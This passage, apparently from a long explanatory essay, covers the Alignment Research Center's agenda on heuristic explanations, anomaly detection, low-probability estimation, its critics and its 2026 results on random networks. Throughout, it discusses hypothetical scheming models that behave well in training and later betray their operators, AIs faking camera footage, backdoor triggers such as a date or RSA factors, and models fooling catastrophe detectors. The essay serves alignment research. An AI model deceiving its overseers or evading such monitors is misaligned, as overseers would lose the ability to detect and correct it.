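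In Matolcsi's last months at ARC, the team avoided the problem by studying small networks trained on exact tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. ARC later released networks of this kind in *AlgZoo* and credited him as a contributor.

Hilton at first defended a more limited goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that applies convincingly to neural networks. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) and low probability estimation (LPE) would serve mainly as proofs of concept. Matolcsi answered that even this framework would probably have to deal with empirical regularities to work on many different networks. After discussing it with others, Hilton agreed that Matolcsi was "basically right" about any realistic use in alignment, because any realistic model that might be misaligned will have learned from real data.

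The only exception Hilton could think of was LPE with both the inputs and the catastrophe defined mathematically. For example, one network could turn random numbers into inputs and another could judge whether the result is catastrophic. The rate of catastrophe is then a purely mathematical quantity. But someone has to train the first network on real data, and then its behaviour needs explaining too. Neither Hilton nor Matolcsi found this exception compelling. Hilton still expected regularities to be easier to tackle once ARC had a notion of heuristic explanation, but he now wanted to do some work on both in parallel.

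In 2026, Christiano gave a different answer. A year earlier, ARC had expected to treat even some logical facts, such as the value of a queen in chess, as empirical regularities. He called that "scary", because it is then hard to say why "the model tells the truth" should need an explanation. ARC now thinks that everything a network does in a purely computational setting has an explanation, and that only data from an unknown source introduces brute facts. On this view, researchers should be able to calculate from the weights how much losing its queen lowers a chess model's chance of beating a given opponent, and more accurately than by playing out many games.

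Mike Winer explained the reasoning in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview ARC published in 2026. Nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help or relationship advice, so someone has to measure it. Winer thinks it is safe to learn these frequencies from samples because nothing has optimised nature to fool us. But gradient descent has heavily optimised the model's weights to look good to us, so ARC won't trust samples of the model's behaviour.

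In his simplest example, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known width and an unknown centre. The designers estimate the centre from *T* sample inputs, then use the model's weights to calculate its average output over that curve. The squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*, as it does when they run the model on the samples, but it is smaller for the same *T*.

This removes the objection about the well-behaved model. "The model behaves well" is a claim about what its weights compute, so ARC can't accept it from tests alone. Christiano also wants the facts about the data to be as simple as possible. A network needs very few parameters to represent that "Obama" follows "Barack", but a data source that produces only situations in which one particular model behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. Christiano thought no learning system would settle on such a hypothesis.

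The drawback is a much stricter demand, since ARC can no longer excuse a failure on a computational task by calling the behaviour an empirical regularity. Separating the data from the model is also still mostly an idea. Winer said ARC had spent very little time thinking about it concretely, and Christiano was content to leave it until ARC could explain networks in purely computational settings. The separation looks less safe when the inputs come from other AI systems or from people trying to trigger bad behaviour, because those inputs may well be optimised to mislead.

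### Spending a limited budget on the right explanations

When Matolcsi worked at ARC, the plan was for an automatic search to build the explanation piece by piece, guided by a loss that scored each piece's importance, rather than to draw a sharp line between what needs explaining and what doesn't. The search would stop after using some manageable fraction of the computation used to train the model, and by then it had to have explained anything that could hide deception. For instance, if a model behaves well only as a way to gain power, the search has to discover this without using up its computation on harmless facts.

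Matolcsi called this problem *capacity allocation* and said ARC had no solution. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned a theory that connects the two. An explanation that derived both from gravity would normally count as better. But a search that rewards such connections might use its compute to rediscover Newton's theory. The search could then need arbitrarily more compute than training did.

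Ignoring facts about the outside world wouldn't solve this. The model's picture of the world may be hard to separate from its reasoning, and some of that picture matters, such as what the model expects to encounter after deployment. The model may also be unaware of many causes of its own behaviour, as people are of theirs.

One commenter suggested that gradient descent already solves a similar problem. It memorises some things, such as "Obama", and finds general rules for others, such as falling apples, without being told which to do. A suitable loss for explanations might do the same. Matolcsi replied that training only has to find a fairly simple model that predicts well, and a scheming model can meet both conditions. The search for explanations, by contrast, has to expose scheming reliably, even when this improves neither the predictions nor the simplicity.

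ARC also tried working backwards from catastrophes. Suppose a weaker, trusted model can recognise any catastrophic action if it thinks for long enough, but is too slow to check every action. The designers could join this model to the untrusted one and ask why the combined system so rarely reports a catastrophe. They would then need to explain only the parts of the untrusted model that affect this report. Matolcsi said ARC had no method for tracing the report back to those parts.

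In his second post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, he considered an easier version of the problem that ARC called *safe distillation*. A trusted model slowly works out the right answer, and the task is to notice quickly when a faster, untrusted model would give a different one. His example used a strong chess network as the fast model and minimax, which searches every possible continuation of a game, as the slow one. The two often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine which parts of the network would correspond to which parts of the search. He believed that most of ARC's theoretical work during his time there assumed a slow, reliable detector, so if he was right, much of that work had a weak starting point.

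Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC no longer seemed to need capacity allocation to explain a model. Instead of a single heuristic estimator of *X* given an argument π, ARC now imagines a family of them, one for each amount of computation *m*:

G<sub>*m*</sub>(*X* | π)

If *X* describes a random network, π can be empty, but for a trained network π has to describe the structure that training created. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes to find one π with roughly a trillion parameters that helps answer any typical question about the network. A very specific question that takes *n* bits to state may need another *n* bits of advice. π doesn't have to include the endless unimportant details, because the estimator handles them by computing for longer.

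Nobody then has to decide in advance which behaviours to explain. But π has to capture *all* of the structure a model has learned, and a search has to find π with a feasible amount of computation. Christiano accepted that this makes the agenda "look a lot more ambitious", and said it moves the difficulty to the earlier steps. Those steps are far from worked out. According to Winer, ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning structure into advice for an estimator.

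Christiano acknowledged that a smaller version of the allocation problem remains for the data. ARC has to decide which facts about the data to model, and it wants roughly those the AI has learned. In the gravity example, a preference for simple facts might still reward finding the law behind the apples and the Moon. Christiano expects that learning whatever is needed to predict the AI's loss will capture at least everything the AI could have learned. That is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that the search will find only those facts.

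Matolcsi also found the timing daunting. ARC plans to build the explanation while the model trains, and language models spend most of their training learning to predict the next word. The explanation would have to account for that skill, then adapt easily to a question such as why a diamond appears safe. If a company were fine-tuning a model from years earlier, ARC would have missed the start of training and might need the company to train a new model. This problem remains in the newer plan, because ARC still thinks it must watch training in case it can't tell how a model works from the finished weights alone.

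### Explanations that depend on tools and goals

A model that runs code in a Python interpreter succeeds partly because the interpreter works, and one that searches the web depends on what the web contains. An explanation derived from the weights can't include all of this. ARC had told Matolcsi that the explanation need only contain as much as the model knows. But ARC also wanted to explain why the model actually succeeds, which isn't the same as why the model believes it will succeed, and he never understood how the two aims fit together.

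Christiano said the goal was to explain the actual success. The explanation would include facts about the environment (for example, that a calculator gives accurate results). ARC would learn these facts by training them to make good predictions. This largely turns Matolcsi's question into the data problem that ARC has set aside.

Explanations that depend on someone's goals are harder to deal with. Matolcsi expects to find food in a shop because its employees are competent and it is their job to fill the shelves, although he has no idea how the food gets there. He called such explanations *teleological* and thought any concise account of a world full of agents would need them. But if the whole explanation for the diamond on the screen is that a very competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, it fits an AI that guards the diamond and one that fakes the footage equally well. The same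 problem arises if the AI hires people or builds another AI to do the job.

Christiano agreed that if an AI builds another AI, both people and the first AI will be uncertain whether the new one is aligned. He said ARC's agenda offers a way to align systems of the current kind, not a guarantee that all future systems will be aligned. That limit is reasonable, but it doesn't cover an AI that hires people and *knows* they will tamper with the cameras, which is the kind of knowledge ELK is meant to elicit. Matolcsi's question about how much of an explanation may depend on goals still needs an answer.

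### False alarms

Readers had worried since 2022 that MAD would flag clever new defences. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi imagined a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots into the vault. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's nanobots, and the diamond falls back into place. If training contained no nanobots, it is hard to say whether the diamond stayed in the vault "for the usual reason". Matolcsi doubted that any definition would count this defence as normal but camera tampering as abnormal.

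His colleagues agreed that such outlandish cases would cause false alarms, but he expected false alarms constantly, even when a robber used a slightly different drill. He admitted that the disagreement might not mean much, since nobody had an algorithm whose false alarms they could count.

As a remedy, ARC proposed using the predictor to work out what the cameras would show if the AI carried out only some of its actions, and flagging the plan if the pictures contradict each other. If the designers delete half the actions from a plan to fake the footage, one camera may show a diamond and another an empty pedestal. Deleting half the actions from an honest plan, including the one that locks the door, may let a thief steal the diamond, but every camera will then show that it is gone.

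Matolcsi thought this was clever, and he supported related experiments such as adding noise to a model's activations. But he saw several problems with the proposal:

- A plan with *n* actions has 2<sup>*n*</sup> subsets, far too many to check one by one, though he thought an efficient search could probably get around this.
- An AI that hires people to tamper may take only one relevant action, so deleting it leaves a consistent picture.
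- If the robber also attacks the cameras, an honest AI has to defend each of them. Deleting half of its actions then leaves some cameras exposed and produces contradictory pictures, so the test flags an honest plan. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

Deleting parts of the explanation instead of the actions might handle the case of the hired people, because their tampering with each camera would be a separate part of the explanation. But the explanation of an honest plan also includes facts such as gravity being constant, and Matolcsi had no idea what the cameras would show if that fact were deleted.

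He was also unsure that MAD could catch deceptive alignment. A scheming model behaves well in training and later betrays its operators for what is, in a broad sense, the same reason: doing so helps it gain power. A narrower definition of "the usual reason" might catch the betrayal but would also flag more harmless events. The model might also have committed small, unnoticed acts of sabotage during training, in which case the betrayal wouldn't be entirely new.

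Hilton said false alarms were among the objections that worried him most. By 2026, ARC had mostly put MAD aside. Winer listed it as optional in ARC's overview. He said nobody had turned it into a well-defined conjecture and that he couldn't "even begin to articulate" how it would work. Christiano still believed explanations would help identify the causes behind what people observe. But he wrote in *Returning to ARC* that ARC hadn't spent much time on this recently, because finding explanations at all was probably the main bottleneck.

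Christiano suggested a partial substitute in reply to a commenter. ARC's methods would never show that a model is "trying" to take over, but they could estimate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. That chance should rise sharply when a takeover attempt starts. It might not rise if the model could also fool the investigators, and Christiano called the idea "far from bulletproof". ELK was meant to solve the case of a theft that no investigation would reveal, so the changes of 2026 leave this objection largely unanswered.

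### Estimates lost in the noise

Matolcsi's third post, *Low Probability Estimation*, assumes enough computation to test a model on 10,000 inputs. Suppose an explanation shows that the model acts catastrophically if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and that each property appears in two of the 10,000 inputs. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three together is:

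(2/10,000)<sup>3</sup> = 8 × 10<sup>−12</sup>

But untrue prompts may also tend to be unkind. If a prompt with the first property had a 1% chance of having the second, and one with both had a 1% chance of having the third, the probability would be 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, or 2,500 times higher. Such a correlation comes from the prompts people write, and the model's weights might not contain it. ARC held that it didn't have to know more about these correlations than the model does. Matolcsi found this reasonable but concluded that LPE would then be little use for predicting how often a deployed model will misbehave. Christiano's distinction between data and model helps show where the missing information is, but doesn't provide it.

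Designers could also use LPE for training without treating its estimates as real-world rates. An attacker would look for distributions of inputs on which catastrophe seems relatively likely, and training would push the estimates down. Matolcsi found this promising but thought such distributions would be hard to find, and he worried that training might exploit errors in the estimates.

He also repeated an old example of Christiano's, in which a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factorise yet. The model can easily check the factors, but until someone finds them, any distribution people construct will give them an astronomically small probability. Even a perfect estimate of the probability that the model misbehaves would be so small that training against it would have no noticeable effect. ARC acknowledged the problem and thought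 it would need either MAD or a more sophisticated form of LPE.

Hilton (2025) argued in *Low probability estimation* that such small probabilities matter because a rare failure can become much more common when conditions change. His example was a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. This trigger is easier to deal with than Christiano's, because designers can write inputs that mention 2032 and make them as common as they like, but they can't write down prime factors that nobody knows.

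More basically, Matolcsi doubted whether good estimates are possible at all. His example was estimating the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random words from a dictionary, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". He thought a reliable estimate was clearly impossible because a text can reach that ending in so many ways.

ARC usually replied that it only had to know such probabilities as well as the model does, or sometimes as well as gradient descent does. Matolcsi tried for a year to understand the second version, and wrote that when he repeated it he was "just regurgitating half-remembered words". The first version makes sense if a scheming model has its own estimate of how likely its trigger is. But getting that estimate out of the model is itself an ELK problem, so he didn't see how LPE would help. ARC has since adopted an easier standard to check. Shallow Review's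 *Heuristic explanations*, part of an outside survey of alignment research, describes the current aim as predictions at least as accurate as sampling.

The evidence for LPE in 2025 was thin. Matolcsi counted two results, the first being Wu and Hilton's experiment, in which the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than importance sampling. The second was a mathematical result in a simplified setting, which he had worked on himself and thought had little practical relevance. He didn't consider the experiment conclusive, but he objected to people counting it as support for ARC's ideas.

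### One general theory or several smaller ones

Dmitry Vaintrob, who came to the field from mathematics and spent about three months at ARC on a work trial in 2024, criticised the foundation of the agenda. In his comments on Hilton's 2024 overview, he agreed that it is useful to ask which parts of a system can be treated as noise or as independent. But he saw no strong evidence that the answer would produce a general theory of explanation able to support the rest of ARC's diagram. He compared ARC to Stephen Wolfram, who hopes to derive all of physics from cellular automata, grids of simple cells like the Game of Life. Cellular automata can be interesting, and even useful to physicists, without being the basis of physics.

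Vaintrob wanted ARC to make smaller claims and test them on real networks. For example, an image generator has to produce the random texture of a cat's fur, and ARC had no guess about which independence assumption would describe that texture. He liked surprise accounting as a way to measure an existing explanation but didn't think it showed how to find one.

He also questioned whether a theory of alignment should assume as little as possible. Successful theories in physics often depend on mild assumptions that remain true when a system changes slightly. If similar assumptions hold for neural networks, ARC's worst-case method could make the problem harder than necessary.

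Hilton called this probably the best critique of ARC's agenda since it began working on heuristic explanations, and said he could not fully rebut it. He was comfortable defending the broad aim of explaining networks mathematically, but less comfortable defending any particular formalism, and thought ARC had focused too much on a very specific one in the past. He argued that interpretability based on stories people can understand had so far rarely beaten simple baselines on practical tasks. Vaintrob thought beating baselines was the wrong test for a young science, because by that standard Darwin would have deserved no credit until breeders used his ideas. Hilton replied that they did not disagree much, since ARC was already trying out its ideas on toy networks.

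In early 2025, Vaintrob withdrew part of his criticism. He had thought that ARC was confusing two separate subjects, logical proof and statistical estimation, but a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson persuaded him that the no-coincidence principle connects them. A circuit may always output zero because its last step depends on the truth of some instances of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Explaining that circuit requires mathematics. Part of a circuit may also scramble its input into 100 random-looking bits, which have a probability of 1/2<sup>100</sup> of all being zero. A general language for explaining circuits would need to express both kinds of reason.

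Vaintrob still expected any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle to fail. Some true mathematical statements have no proof, and cryptography can hide the reason for a pattern from anyone without a secret key. But people can do a lot with logic despite its limits, and he thought ARC's question was worth studying for a similar reason.

Matolcsi doubted the principle even for ordinary mathematics. He pointed to the Hadamard conjecture, which holds that for every multiple of four there is a square table of that size, filled with +1 and −1, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe the conjecture, but ARC could not find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore had to believe either that the conjecture was false or that it had a simple explanation nobody had found. Matolcsi thought this was an awkward basis for an alignment plan.

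Vaintrob's change of mind is some evidence that ARC is asking a coherent question, but it doesn't address his original complaint that the rest of the diagram lacks support. Christiano's 2026 replies make the no-coincidence principle more important, because ARC can no longer make exceptions for logical facts.

### How far anyone could follow the plan

Soon after joining ARC, Matolcsi offered to write more about its plans for the public. He kept putting it off because he couldn't describe them in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who had the fullest vision of the agenda. He never managed it while at ARC, and he took much of the blame for how little ARC had published about its plans. Vaintrob had similar trouble and left his work trial without an answer to his main question. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, also mentions ARC's reputation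 for being unusually theoretical and abstract.

The table sets ARC's main public work beside changes in its staff.

| Year | Main public work | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | ELK report | Christiano and Xu |
| 2022 | Prize contest, paper on the presumption of independence, posts on MAD and on finding explanations | Two researchers at the start of the year |
| 2023 | Hiring notice with some open mathematical problems | Three permanent members of the theory team by mid-year, and Matolcsi joins in October |
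| 2024 | Papers on backdoors, heuristic estimators and rare outputs, post on surprise accounting, overview by Hilton | ARC pauses hiring in January, and Christiano leaves by April |
| 2025 | Computational no-coincidence principle, progress update on competing with sampling | Matolcsi leaves in January, and ARC pauses hiring again in April |
| 2026 | AlgZoo, posts on estimation methods, public contest, new overview | Christiano returns as executive director |

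The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was never large, and in early 2022 it hoped to add only one or two people. It paused hiring in April 2025 and expected to resume around August. Shallow Review estimates that one to ten people work full-time on heuristic explanations. ARC says most of its team first joined as visiting researchers, usually for about ten weeks.

ARC published several technical pieces in 2024 alone, so the record doesn't support a charge of silence. But for a long time outsiders lacked an account of how the pieces fitted together. In 2022, ARC introduced its main post on MAD as "not a polished product intended to be understandable to many people". Hilton's overview did much to fill the gap, but it appeared almost three years after the ELK report.

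Christiano's absence probably made things harder, because he was one of the two people with the fullest picture of the plan. Longterm Wiki's *Personnel*, a secondary source, mentions his new role at the US AI Safety Institute, so he was off the staff for roughly nine of Matolcsi's fifteen months at ARC.

But the plan was also unfinished, so Matolcsi could not have understood all of it. Christiano wrote in 2026 that Matolcsi had gone "a bit out on a limb" in describing ARC's position on capacity allocation, because ARC "didn't really have a clear view in 2025".

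The plan has also changed quickly since then. Winer wrote that much of what ARC now considers central is missing from both Hilton's overview and Matolcsi's posts. He admitted that ARC still has no clear definition of "mechanistic", although he could give examples of what the word rules out. Under the newer plan, ARC can ask academics to find estimators for kinds of computation they already know well, but Winer thought the work on real data still required too much background to hand to outsiders.

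## 2025 to 2026: a narrower goal, and results on random networks

During 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a measurable goal. In *Competing with sampling*, Eric Neyman described it as predicting a neural network's average output from its weights, at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

Neyman began with a simple scheme for making a model *M* safe. Developers build a *catastrophe detector* C, perhaps a group of GPT-5s that investigates each output at length and returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. They search for a distribution D of inputs that makes catastrophe as likely as possible, and meanwhile train *M* to make it as unlikely as possible. Both steps need the probability of catastrophe:

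𝔼<sub>*x*∼D</sub>[C(*M*(*x*))]

He saw two main problems. A model smarter than the detector could fool it, and sampling takes far too long when catastrophes are rare. ARC's new goal deals with the second problem.

Suppose the detector returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Suppose also that the structure of *M* and D shows the conditions to be independent. The probability of catastrophe is then:

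(10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>3</sup> = 10<sup>−18</sup>

Direct sampling would take about 10<sup>18</sup> runs to find this. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 million runs, and fewer if someone also understands why each condition holds. All of the reduction comes from knowing that the conditions are independent. An estimator that assumes independence needs a justification for it, because correlations like those in Matolcsi's example of untrue and unkind prompts would make its answer far too low.

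### The matching sampling principle

Let *M*<sub>θ</sub> now stand for the whole computation, including the detector, with parameters θ. Its input *x* is a string of random bits. This setup still covers realistic pictures or text, because the first part of *M*<sub>θ</sub> can be a generator that produces them from the random bits.

Sampling sets the standard. The average of 1/ε² random runs has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of a single output, so ε = 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 runs. ARC's *matching sampling principle* (MSP) is the conjecture that an estimator with a suitable explanation can do as well without relying on samples. In the first version, every architecture *M* has an estimator G, and every setting of the parameters θ has an explanation π, such that for every ε:

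- π is at most a constant number of times as long as θ
- G takes at most a constant number of times as long as 1/ε² runs of *M*<sub>θ</sub>
- (G(θ, π, ε) − 𝔼<sub>*x*</sub>[*M*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*)])² ≤ ε² Var<sub>*x*</sub>[*M*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*)]
- G is mechanistic.

ARC limits the length partly because it wants to build π while the network trains. It also thinks an object with much more structure than its own size would be an outrageous coincidence, of the kind the no-coincidence principle rules out.

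ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but Neyman gave an example. Suppose a simple heuristic argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, and that the estimator then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would conclude that the average is 1. A mechanistic estimator should return:

100/2<sup>*n*</sup>

where *n* is the number of input bits. The 100 inputs it has tried count as 1 each, and all the others still count as 0, because it has seen nothing in the network's structure that connects them to the ones it tried. With *n* = 100, its answer is about 8 × 10<sup>−29</sup>. If the network really does always return 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, and the estimator may answer 1 once it has that explanation.

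Anyone predicting the next output would do better to trust the sample. But the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) rule makes sense for a model that might behave well on every input anyone tests and badly on others, because relying on samples means assuming that such inputs don't exist. The principle depends heavily on the condition that the algorithm be mechanistic, which is undefined. Without that condition, sampling would meet the requirements on time and error, on average over its random draws, and would need no explanation. ARC said its opinions about what counts as mechanistic were strong enough to guide research, and offered the rough test of whether the algorithm avoids random and pseudorandom sampling.

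Neyman's argument for the principle uses a circuit with 100 input bits. By a simple heuristic argument, the circuit should output 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%, a gap too large to be chance. Detecting this gap by sampling would take about 10,000 runs. The gap may arise because several gates share inputs. If so, π can include a description of the resulting correlation, and G can use it to correct its estimate without running the circuit.

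Or perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. Chance alone often produces a deviation that large among 1,024 cases, so it needs no explanation. π therefore contains only the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and G tries all 1,024 combinations. If G has time for only 512, it counts those and assumes that half of the rest give 1. Its squared error is then around 1/512, only slightly better than sampling. Because of cases like this, ARC asks only that the estimator match sampling in general. ARC expects big gains on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones.

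### Questions that the explanation cannot anticipate

The first version has an obvious flaw because π can contain the answer. The average output is a single number, so someone can write it into π, and G can copy it without any information about how the network works.

ARC's repair was to give the network a second input *c*, which acts as a randomly chosen question. The explanation can depend on θ but not on *c*, and G has to estimate the average over *x* for whichever *c* comes up. If *c* has 100 bits, there are 2<sup>100</sup> possible questions, too many for π to list the answers. The error condition becomes:

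𝔼<sub>*c*</sub>[(G(θ, π, *c*, ε) − 𝔼<sub>*x*</sub>[*M*<sub>θ</sub>(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² 𝔼<sub>*c*</sub>[Var<sub>*x*</sub>[*M*<sub>θ</sub>(*c*, *x*)]]

The other conditions stay the same. G only has to do well on average over *c*, because *c* could be a computer program, and no explanation written beforehand could cover the structure of every program. The principle has to hold for every network, but G may do badly on a few questions, so the guarantee doesn't cover an adversary who can choose the question.

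The "train and explain" version of the principle also covers how to find a good explanation, since one that nobody can find is of little use. In this version, a training algorithm T turns a random seed *s* into parameters. The seed includes the random starting weights and the random choice of training data at each step. Under the principle, every T has an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation, and E's running time is at most a constant multiple of T's. The estimator has to match sampling on average over both *c* and *s*. Intuitively, E follows the steps of T and adds to the explanation as T adds structure to the network.

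If E takes as long as training does, explaining a model doubles the total time needed to produce it, which Neyman called "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". This allows more than the small overhead that Christiano and colleagues wanted in 2021.

G doesn't check that π is true. For example, training might try many random settings and keep one whose average output is unusually high by chance. E can report this because it has access to the training process, but it has no short proof, so G has to rely on π without verifying it. Neyman found this acceptable because a solution to the "train and explain" version would include a guarantee that E produces good explanations. Requiring G to check them could multiply G's running time by the length of θ, which he didn't expect to be feasible. The guarantee therefore applies only when E has access to the training process, not just the finished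 weights.

### Half-spaces, random products and a trained layer

Neyman reported results on three kinds of problem. ARC hadn't yet published any of them in full, and he gave sketches of the methods.

The first problem concerns random *half-spaces*. It starts with *k* random arrows from the centre of a sphere in *n* dimensions. Each arrow splits the sphere into the half it points towards and the half it points away from. The task is to estimate what fraction of the sphere lies in all *k* of the halves that the arrows point towards. With two arrows, the answer depends only on the angle between them, and is 1/4 at 90 degrees and 1/3 at 60 degrees. No such simple rule exists for many arrows. The problem is equivalent to estimating how often a one-layer network outputs only zeros when each neuron applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

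ARC's algorithm starts with a function that equals 1 everywhere and multiplies it by one half-space at a time. After each multiplication, it replaces the result with the best polynomial approximation of degree *d*, where *d* is the largest whole number with:

*n*<sup>*d*</sup> ≤ 1/ε²

For example, competing with a million samples in 100 dimensions requires polynomials of degree 3. The algorithm ends by calculating the exact average of the last polynomial. The obvious way to fit the polynomials is too slow, but ARC found a fast enough method by writing them in terms of Hermite polynomials, which suit inputs that follow a bell curve.

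The same approach works for other products of random functions with enough symmetry. ARC used it to estimate both how often a random assignment satisfies a random logic formula and the permanent of a table filled at random with +1 and −1. ARC had no solution for arrows drawn from an arbitrary lopsided distribution, or for arrows chosen by a learning algorithm.

Only one of the problems involved learned weights. It was a two-layer network with a very wide, random first layer and a second layer trained by gradient descent. Training can make higher-order correlations important, so ARC didn't expect cumulant propagation to work here. Instead, ARC treated the network's output, before the last activation function, as a high-degree polynomial in the inputs, and put the polynomial's coefficients into π. The average output is then an infinite sum over ways of combining those coefficients. ARC could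 calculate the sum by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but was still looking for a faster method for smaller, though still large, hidden layers.

This unfinished case is the most relevant to the larger plan because it is the only one in which the explanation, π, is not empty. Half-spaces and networks with random weights have no learned structure to explain.

The remaining problem was to estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with random weights. In 2025, ARC had an algorithm, an experiment and a sketch of a proof. The full version followed in May 2026.

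### How cumulant propagation works, layer by layer

An MLP alternates between multiplying a list of numbers by a table of weights and applying a fixed nonlinear function to each result. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied networks with *L* hidden layers of *n* neurons each, random weights with variance 2/*n*, and inputs that follow a standard bell curve. (Gabriel Wu, who studied rare outputs in 2024, is a different researcher.) The estimator receives the weights of one particular network and has to predict the average of each output over random inputs, whereas most theory about random networks fixes the input and averages over possible weights.

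The estimator keeps track of *cumulants*. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Cumulants of order three and above measure how far the values depart from a joint bell curve, for which they would all be zero. The procedure is:

1. Choose a maximum order *K*. Record a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for each input, and 0 for all other cumulants.
2. At each table of weights, calculate the new cumulants as weighted sums of the old ones. This step adds no error.
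3. At each nonlinear function, replace the function with a polynomial that fits it well around the neuron's estimated mean and variance. Use the polynomial to estimate the cumulants after the function from those before it, up to order *K*.
4. Repeat until the last layer, then return the means.

A network with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Let the first layer compute *z*₁ = *x*₁ and *z*₂ = 0.6*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. ReLU raises each mean to about 0.399 and lowers each variance to about 0.341. The covariance after ReLU is the sum of a series:

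0.25 × 0.6 + 0.0796 × 0.6² + … ≈ 0.180

The next neuron subtracts one value from the other. The result has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.180 = 0.322. If it followed a bell curve, its average after another ReLU would be 0.399 × √0.322, or about 0.23. The table compares this with a cruder estimate and with the true average.

| What the estimator tracks | Estimated average output |
|---|---|
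| Means and variances only | 0.33 |
| Means, variances and the covariance | 0.23 |
| Exact answer | 0.18 |

The remaining error arises because the difference doesn't follow a bell curve. It is exactly 0 whenever both *z*₁ and *z*₂ are negative, which happens about 35% of the time. Higher cumulants describe such departures from a bell curve. A layer of two neurons is a hard case for the method, since in a wide random layer each neuron adds up many weakly related values, and the sum follows a bell curve much more closely.

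The covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√*n*, so in a wide network its higher powers are tiny and the series can stop early. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink with width, so stopping early there leaves an error that widening the network doesn't remove. Wu and colleagues therefore handle separately the terms in which the same neuron appears more than once, and for odd *K* they also track one extra total from the next order up. When they removed both adjustments, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

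Higher orders take more computation because there are more cumulants to track. At width 256, there are 65,536 second-order cumulants, about 17 million third-order ones and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, though many are duplicates. When *K* is 3 or more, storing the highest-order cumulants more compactly cuts the running time by a factor of about *n* without changing the answer.

### What the paper proves and measures

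Wu and colleagues proved two theorems about networks of fixed depth as the width *n* grows. Each run of the network takes about *n*² operations, so sampling needs about *n*²/ε². The basic algorithm matches this up to a constant factor. When ε² is at most about 1/*n*², the compact version needs only about *n*/ε² operations, which is fewer than sampling by a factor proportional to the width.

The theorems cover average accuracy over random weights, and only for polynomial activation functions, which exclude ReLU. Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proofs. The constants also depend on depth in a way the theorems don't specify. The researchers conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of one run, is at most a constant times (*L*/*n*)<sup>*K*</sup>. If so, increasing the depth *L* would offset the benefit of increasing the width *n*.

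The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. They covered *K* from 1 to 4, with five random networks for each setting, and measured the true averages with about 17 billion runs. At width 256, when both methods used the same number of arithmetic operations, the compact algorithms had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling on networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less on networks with four. On networks with eight hidden layers, they had more error than sampling once *K* reached 4. Results for two other activation functions were similar.

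These are large gains over the standard method, at least for shallow networks, but they are measured in arithmetic operations, not running time. Wu and colleagues subtracted redundant operations that a better implementation could avoid, and the algorithms spent most of their running time on minor operations that barely affect the count. They expect more engineering to fix this. They also tested a version of sampling that spreads its inputs more evenly than chance, which improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

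The results on rare events are closer to ARC's purpose. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 above a threshold of 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average became a small probability. The network had four hidden layers of 256 neurons. With enough computation for 5,695 samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero when the probability is below about 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation still had a relative error under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller, and it beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were almost 10,000 times smaller.

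That is much better than the result of Wu and Hilton's 2024 experiment, where the methods based on activations did worse than importance sampling. But that experiment used trained language models, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the method and how much from the easier networks.

The estimates can also guide training, because gradient descent can adjust weights to lower an estimated loss. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16 without running either network on samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspected this was because their guarantees cover only random networks, and a network is no longer random once it starts learning. If such training worked on real models, developers could teach a model to avoid a disaster that had never come up in training.

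Fischer and others, whom Wu and colleagues credit, had already applied cumulant propagation to MLPs in 2022 and trained small models with it, but their implementation stopped at covariances. The 2026 paper extends the method to any order, proves how the error shrinks with width, and compares how much computation it and sampling need.

ARC hopes to build good estimators for networks with random weights as a starting point, then adapt them to each step of training. Wu and colleagues suggest splitting the weights into a structured part selected by training and a random remainder. Nobody has yet shown how to do this, and ARC's methods still fail on some very small structured networks.

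### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a public contest with the competition host AIcrowd because of the weakness at depth. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC said it was very confident that someone could improve its methods significantly.

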